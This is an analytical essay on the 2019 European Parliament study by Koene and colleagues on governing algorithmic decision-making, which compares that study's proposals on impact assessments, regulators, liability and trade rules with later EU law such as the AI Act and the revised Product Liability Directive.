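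The recommendations do not make the car's manufacturer strictly liable. Taken literally, they give someone refused insurance an easier route to compensation than someone run over by an approved car. Other laws might help the injured person, but the main liability rule in a scheme based on risk should cover the highest-risk tier.

Suppose an insurer's software rejects an application for health cover. The regulator might rate this as medium. The rejection is reversible if the applicant can try another insurer, unless they all use the same software.

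Koene and colleagues use an insurance refusal to explain strict liability, but their example describes a reversed burden of proof. The applicant would have to show only that she suffered harm, and the insurer would need to disclose enough about its system to prove that it had valid grounds. An insurer that proved this would not have to pay, whereas under strict liability it would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. If a refusal counts as harm, strict liability would make insurers compensate even the people they turned down for good reasons, and insurers would gain nothing by explaining their decisions. A reversed burden of proof would give them a reason to be open, which is what Koene and colleagues want.

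The study also reviews a proposed "right to reasonable inferences" but leaves it out of its policy options. The right would require the insurer to justify in advance why, for instance, a postcode is a fair basis for predicting someone's health. That would address the refusal more directly than a claim for damages.

A music recommender would be in the lowest tier, since a listener who dislikes a song can skip it. Under the explanatory text, the company would accept more liability, though listeners would seem to have little to sue for. Musicians have more at stake, because they could gradually lose their income if the recommender is biased against them. Koene and colleagues describe a similar bias in Facebook's Trending Topics feature, which drew on a list of 1,000 trusted news sources. The list included no outlets from many countries, especially in Africa and eastern Europe, so the feature's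 recommendations favoured English-language news.

### Weak points in the design

The music example shows the trouble with testing for reversibility, because small decisions can each look trivial and reversible even when they add up to the kind of harm that Koene and colleagues warn about. The regulator could allow for this by rating a system's total effect, since the matrix includes scale of use. It could also investigate a suspicious pattern later, but someone would have to notice it first.

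Much therefore depends on the matrix, which does not exist yet. Koene and colleagues set out to recommend a metric for how closely to regulate a system, but they list factors without weights or thresholds and leave the rest to the regulator. A company could not tell from the study which tier its product belonged to.

Confidential assessments are a more serious weakness. To protect trade secrets, a company could replace each public stage of an AIA with a private submission under a non-disclosure agreement. But people who live near a test route for driverless cars may know about hazards that neither the company nor the regulator has considered. Koene and colleagues could have applied the compromise from their procurement rules, which let a vendor keep only some core methods secret.

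A liability discount for certified products could reduce a customer's compensation for harm caused by a version that evaluators had not checked. Koene and colleagues cite research on consumer software that vendors had certified to the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity standard. Because of time pressure, vendors often sold a newer version than the one evaluated. Scherer would have courts check that a product matches its certified design, but the third option does not mention such a check. Nor does it specify the discount, which could be a cap on damages or a return to proving fault.

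Certifiers also need standards to certify against, and in 2019 no international standards dealt directly with algorithmic decisions. Koene and colleagues expected the first to take 1.5 to four years, which would be roughly between autumn 2020 and spring 2023. They were right about several. The engineering association IEEE's standard on transparency, IEEE 7001, is dated 2021, and two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, on AI terminology (22989) and on how organisations govern their use of AI (38507), are dated 2022. But IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, is dated 2024, so an insurer that wanted to certify its software as free of unjustified bias would have waited about five years for the most relevant standard.

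### Objections to a single regulator

A new agency could duplicate the work of existing regulators, since a transport authority already knows about cars and a financial regulator about insurance. Tutt replies that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. Separate agencies could then treat it differently and fail to share what they learned. This argument has become stronger since companies began building many products on the same general-purpose AI models. Carpenter (2024) describes newer proposals to apply FDA-style approval to such models before they go on sale.

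Tutt wants his agency to have the final say on the safety of algorithms in any product. Koene and colleagues more cautiously propose a regulator that would advise and coordinate with existing ones. They do not say whether it would be a European or a national body, or who would decide if it disagreed with a transport authority about a car.

Another worry is that industry might capture the regulator. Tutt concedes the risk but thinks scattered authority is more likely to lead to incoherence and inaction. He also quotes the view that two agencies are harder to capture than one, which supports the European study's shared arrangement more than it supports a single agency with final authority. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* adds that approval could become box-ticking and draw effort away from enforcing existing law.

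Some critics object to advance approval altogether. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* treats it as part of an "onslaught" of regulation that also includes impact statements, "nutrition labels", wider liability and a global regulator. The 2019 study contains a version of each of these. Tutt answers that some regulation is inevitable and that a planned system is better than a series of late reactions.

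Tutt supports this with the history of the FDA. In 1937 an American company sold a children's medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, and the next year Congress required drugs to pass a review before sale. Tutt would like an agency for algorithms to exist before a similar disaster happens. The comparison works fairly well for cars and surgical software, but less well for algorithms used in lending and hiring, where small harms are spread across many people and investigators cannot trace them to a single product.

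Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* criticizes risk regulation for a different reason, arguing that it tends to try to improve a harmful technology and neglects whether anyone should use it. The top tier partly meets this objection because the regulator can reject a proposed use. In the lower tiers, nobody has to consider before launch whether the technology should be used.

### Objections to strict liability

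Strict liability makes companies pay for harm even when they were careful, which may discourage useful products. Supporters usually reply that a company can spread the cost over its customers or insure against it, while the victim often cannot. Scherer's scheme also lets careful companies avoid strict liability through certification.

Causation is harder to deal with. Kaminski (2023) writes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that AI's harms arguably strain traditional liability, and that lawmakers have understandably turned to regulating risk instead. A rejected job applicant who no longer has to prove fault still has to find out that software was involved and show that it caused her rejection. If several companies contributed to the system, she also has to decide whom to sue. Joint and several liability would spare her that choice, but the recommendations do not include it. The regulator's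 contact point could help her bring a claim, and its investigators could look for a pattern she cannot see.

The US government had still not settled these questions years later. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, asks what role strict and fault-based liability should play, and how either should interact with rules that apply in advance. It also asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. The European study should answer this question too, because a certifier whose mistake lowers a victim's compensation should probably pay the difference.

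### An international forum and access to source code

National rules have limited effect when the developer is abroad. Koene and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that developers use to train image recognition. More than 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only 3% from China and India together. Software could recognise an American bride in white, but labelled a photograph of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". Koene and colleagues suggest that developers may need to report how they have adapted a system for a different society.

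Governments have reasons not to require transparency. Many see AI as a race with one winner, which leads them to put performance ahead of transparency, and foreign companies may regard a transparency rule as protectionism. Koene and colleagues are encouraged by the GDPR, which was also suspected of being protectionist but inspired similar laws in countries such as Brazil. They conclude that the EU is well placed to lead.

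Koene and colleagues' main recommendation is a permanent Algorithm Governance Forum, where governments, companies and others would exchange good practice and policy expertise. This is more modest than the proposals they review. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had proposed an international AI organisation that would also set standards, and Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant had proposed a global coordinating committee linked to regional ones. Koene and colleagues do not specify the forum's members, funding or powers. They complain that international work is scattered across UN bodies, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 and G20, but a forum without authority over any of these could add to the fragmentation.

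Koene and colleagues want the EU to insist in trade negotiations on electronic commerce that regulators keep the ability to investigate algorithms and hold companies to European law. In April 2018 Japan and the United States each submitted a proposal on the subject to the World Trade Organization. Japan's included a ban on the disclosure of trade secrets such as source code and proprietary algorithms, and the American one had sections on protecting source code and preventing forced transfers of technology.

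A secrecy clause in a trade agreement could hinder oversight. Suppose the EU had signed an agreement that forbids governments to demand source code from foreign companies. A regulator asks an American vendor for the code of its insurance software before approving it. The vendor refuses, and the US government complains that the request breaks the agreement. The EU then has to drop the request or defend it in a trade dispute, where the main question is whether the EU kept its promise to the United States rather than whether the software is fair.

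How much the regulator loses would depend on the clause's exact wording. An exception for investigations of suspected offences would let it examine the code after a complaint, but might not cover the routine checks that the top tier requires before launch. If the clause protected algorithms as well as code, a vendor might also try to withhold technical documents. The regulator could still test the software from outside by varying the inputs, provided the vendor gave it access. According to STOA (2019), Castelluccia and Le Métayer's companion study recommends going beyond such testing by giving oversight bodies the right to analyse source code and, if necessary, training data.

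Koene and colleagues suggest that a trade agreement could specify which factors or measures a company must disclose, how often, and in what form. They do not argue that companies should lose all protection for their code.

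## The study's influence on EU debates and law

Several rules in the AI Act and neighbouring EU laws resemble proposals in the 2019 study. This is weak evidence that the study influenced them, because Koene and colleagues took most of their proposals from other people's work, which EU lawmakers could have read directly. Documents in which lawmakers or their staff used the study are better evidence, and most of these come from inside the European Parliament.

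### Who used the study

STOA's own staff did the most to promote the study. Kritikos summarised both STOA studies for a general audience in a May 2019 post. In *EP-Studies on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a news item for the criminal law journal *eucrim*, Wahl described them as a basis for future debates in Parliament.

Theo Karapiperis, the head of Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit, presented the proposals at an innovation summit in Brussels on 4 February 2020. His slides, *Algorithmic decision-making* (Karapiperis, 2020), set out most steps of the AIA and five of the proposed regulator's six tasks. He left out the "threat matrix", the tiers and liability, and presented the regulator itself as a question, "A European regulatory body?" He also added a European ethics committee, which Koene and colleagues had not recommended, and suggested that its work could prepare a general regulation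 on algorithmic decisions.

In October 2020 MEPs voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask the Commission to propose a law on the ethics of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The resolution's preamble lists several STOA papers that Parliament had taken into account, apparently including this study. Such preambles are long and do not link demands to sources, so a mention shows little more than that the drafters knew of the study. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) also lists the study among Parliament's research on AI, but this too shows little more than awareness of it.

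The study's influence on the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, is unproven. Neither the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI nor its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act is known to cite the study. In the impact assessment, the Commission dates the preparatory work to 2018, when it set up a 52-member expert group.

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, four days after the study came out, and had circulated a draft the previous December. The guidelines list transparency and accountability among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They also call for a fundamental rights impact assessment before anyone develops a system that could endanger those rights. Commission officials looking for such an idea would naturally have turned to their own expert group. They could also have drawn on Germany's Data Ethics Commission,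 which in October 2019 proposed five levels of regulation for algorithmic systems according to the harm they could do. Many of the AI Act's procedures, including conformity assessments and market surveillance, come from older EU law on product safety.

Few others had proposed the study's reduced liability for certified systems or its confidential algorithmic impact assessments for the riskiest systems, and the EU adopted neither. The proposals that did reach EU law in some form, such as impact assessments and whistleblower protection, already had many supporters, so they are a weaker test of the study's influence.

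### The four options and current law

The table sets the study's main proposals beside the closest EU law, as it stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal in 2019 | Closest EU law or agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the public "algorithmic literacy" | AI Act, Article 4 | Covers the staff of companies and authorities |
| Standard notices about algorithmic decisions | AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | Only high-risk AI; no standard label |
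| Protect whistleblowers who report any human rights violation | Whistleblower Directive (2019) | Only breaches of EU law in listed fields |
| Help outsiders investigate | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers only, and the largest platforms only |
| AIAs for public bodies | AI Act, Article 27, from December 2027 | No public comment period |
| A specialised regulator | AI Office and national authorities | Divided powers; little advance approval |
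| Strict liability for medium-risk systems | Revised Product Liability Directive | Covers injury, property and data, but not discrimination |
| A global forum | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Broader subject |
| Protect investigations in trade talks | Exceptions in some trade agreements | Wording varies |

Many of the AI Act's rules do not yet apply. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and school admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reasons are that technical standards are late and member states have been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

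The omnibus was part of a larger package that the Commission published in November 2025. Lawmakers separated it from the rest so that the delay would take effect before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They were still negotiating the package's changes to the GDPR in August 2026.

### Public bodies

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest equivalent in EU law to the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure. The duty also covers banks that use AI to score borrowers and companies that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses software to screen job applications normally has no such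 duty, although the Act classes that software as high-risk.

Allocating school places is a high-risk use, so a city that bought software for it would have to do the assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* would require the city to describe how it will use the software, how often and for how long, and which groups the software could affect. The city would also identify specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how staff will supervise the system, and plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. This is close to the self-assessment in an AIA. The city must update the assessment if it finds that any of it is out of date, but it doesn't have to review it on a fixed schedule.

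The Act requires much less procedure around the assessment. The city reports its results to the market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the Act, using a questionnaire that the AI Office must design. The city does not have to wait for approval, publish the full assessment, hold a comment period or plan access for outside researchers. The Act's preamble suggests that authorities could involve affected groups and independent experts, but the Act does not require it.

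Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings, and may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. The public can search the database and read the summaries, except in a closed section for policing, migration and border control. A police tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, the kind of system most like COMPAS, would be in the closed section.

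Someone who thinks the city has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. A family that suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the software can also ask the city to explain the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. Neither right lets residents challenge a weak assessment before the software goes into use, which the AIA would allow.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. MEPs added one in their June 2023 amendments. Their version covered nearly all users of high-risk systems and gave representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond. Governments in the Council then negotiated it down to the narrower present article. Because Parliament had commissioned the study, the MEPs' amendment is the most plausible place to look for its influence. But campaign groups and academics were lobbying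 for such an assessment at the time, so MEPs could have known about the idea without the 2019 study.

The omnibus simplified the procedure further by letting a city that has already done a data protection impact assessment refer to it or copy parts of it into the new assessment. A provider that considers a system on the high-risk list harmless, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task, must still register it, but the omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry. Residents, unlike authorities, cannot ask for the full reasoning. This moved EU law further from the study, which called for exemptions to be open to challenge.

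The delay is longest for systems already in use. If the city installs its software before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A fixed formula written entirely by people may fall outside the Act, because the Act covers only AI and its preamble excludes software that only executes human-written rules. The study's term "algorithmic system" would include the formula.

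One amendment helps with a problem that the study identified, the legal limits on holding the personal data needed to compare results across groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. They may use such data only where it is strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymous data would not work, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. The new rule does not require them to check for bias.

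### Companies

Like Koene and colleagues, the AI Act's drafters matched duties to risk, but they divided systems differently. They banned some practices, such as social scoring, and listed the high-risk uses in an annex. Transparency duties apply to a few other systems, including chatbots, and no specific duties apply to most software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. A company can therefore usually tell from the Act's text which rules apply to it, but it could not have done so from the study's unfinished matrix.

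Reversibility is central to the study's tiers but has a smaller role in the Act, as one of the criteria the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list. Under the Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. An insurer could not argue, for example, that a discriminatory refusal is minor because the applicant can try another company.

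For most uses on the list, providers check their own systems against the AI Act's requirements. Independent bodies check certain biometric systems and many regulated products. The study's third option would require a regulator to approve driverless cars. These fall almost entirely outside the Act, because vehicle law already requires an authority to approve each type of car before sale. The EU left that job with an existing specialist regulator instead of giving it to an AI agency.

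The Commission's AI Office comes closest to the regulator that Koene and colleagues proposed. It first supervised general-purpose models, while national authorities supervised nearly everything else. The omnibus also put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to give access to their systems, act on complaints and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions against companies.

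The AI Office's investigative powers are at least as strong as those proposed in the study, but it has no general power to approve or reject uses of AI. It is responsible for advance checks on the high-risk systems in its remit that need an outside assessment, and independent bodies carry out these checks. It does not supervise an insurer that buys software from another company or help people seek compensation. It is also not independent of the Commission, which promotes the European AI industry as well.

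### Compensation

EU liability law now covers the injury that the study's recommendations left out, but not the refusal that the study uses as its example. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products sold after that date and expressly includes software.

A pedestrian injured by a driverless car would have to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume either the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. Certification does not reduce the compensation.

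The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. According to its preamble, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability, so an applicant refused a loan gets no compensation under it.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the harmful result. This was close to the reversed burden of proof in the study's insurance example. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

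A loan applicant still has some older rights. If the facts suggest discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin, EU equality law requires the lender to prove that there was none. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. This narrows the gap in the GDPR that Koene and colleagues criticised, because the rule on automated decisions can now apply even when a bank clerk makes the final decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Koene and colleagues had made the same argument about formulas, but both rulings interpret the GDPR, which was already in force when their study was published.

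### Public awareness and outside scrutiny

The study's first option aimed to help citizens understand the decisions made about them. The AI Act's literacy rule has little in common with it beyond the word "literacy", since the rule concerns the training of people who work with AI. The original article required companies and authorities to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient knowledge. Since the omnibus, they need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and do not have to guarantee any particular level.

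The Act's notice rule is closer to the study. From December 2027, organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, even if a human makes the final decision. A notice that AI was involved provides much less information than the "nutrition label" in the study, but together with the right to an explanation, it gives a rejected applicant a starting point for questioning the decision.

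The study almost certainly did not influence the Whistleblower Directive. Negotiators agreed on the directive's content in March 2019, weeks before the study was published, although the EU formally adopted it only in October. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Koene and colleagues wanted it to cover every violation of human rights, which it does not. Employees who go to a journalist generally keep their protection only if they first reported to an authority without result, or if the danger is urgent. The directive also protects employees from claims for breach of copyright or trade secrecy if they had reason to think the disclosure was necessary, but it does not extend this protection to journalists who reverse-engineer the software.

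The Digital Services Act of 2022 goes further than the study did on access to data for researchers. Researchers vetted by a national authority can demand internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society. A separate provision gives researchers access to data that is already public on these platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing that access. Koene and colleagues had mainly wanted to help journalists, who usually do not qualify for the internal data unless they work with a research organisation. The access rules also do not cover banks or welfare offices.

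### International bodies and trade agreements

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Like the Algorithm Governance Forum proposed in the study, the dialogue is meant for governments and others to exchange experience, and it cannot bind anyone. The proposal for the dialogue came from the UN's own advisory body and negotiations among UN members, and many people besides Koene and colleagues had suggested a similar forum.

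In September 2024, the EU signed a convention on AI produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU. States that join must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must meet regularly to review how the treaty is working. They can apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

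Koene and colleagues warned about source-code clauses in future trade agreements, but the EU already had one. Its agreement with Japan, in force since February 2019, bars either side from demanding source code from the other's companies. Its specific exceptions mostly cover court, competition and intellectual property cases. A regulator that wanted to check a Japanese vendor's insurance software for bias would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

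EU negotiators were more careful in the later agreement with New Zealand, signed in 2023, which lets regulators and product assessors examine code before or after a product goes on sale, including to check compliance with rules on discrimination and bias. At the World Trade Organization, the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in 2023, and negotiators left the subject out of the text they published in 2024.

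These exceptions matter more now that the AI Act gives authorities a right to see the code of high-risk systems. They can see it only when they need it to check whether a system meets the requirements, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. This order matches the study's preference for testing over code review.
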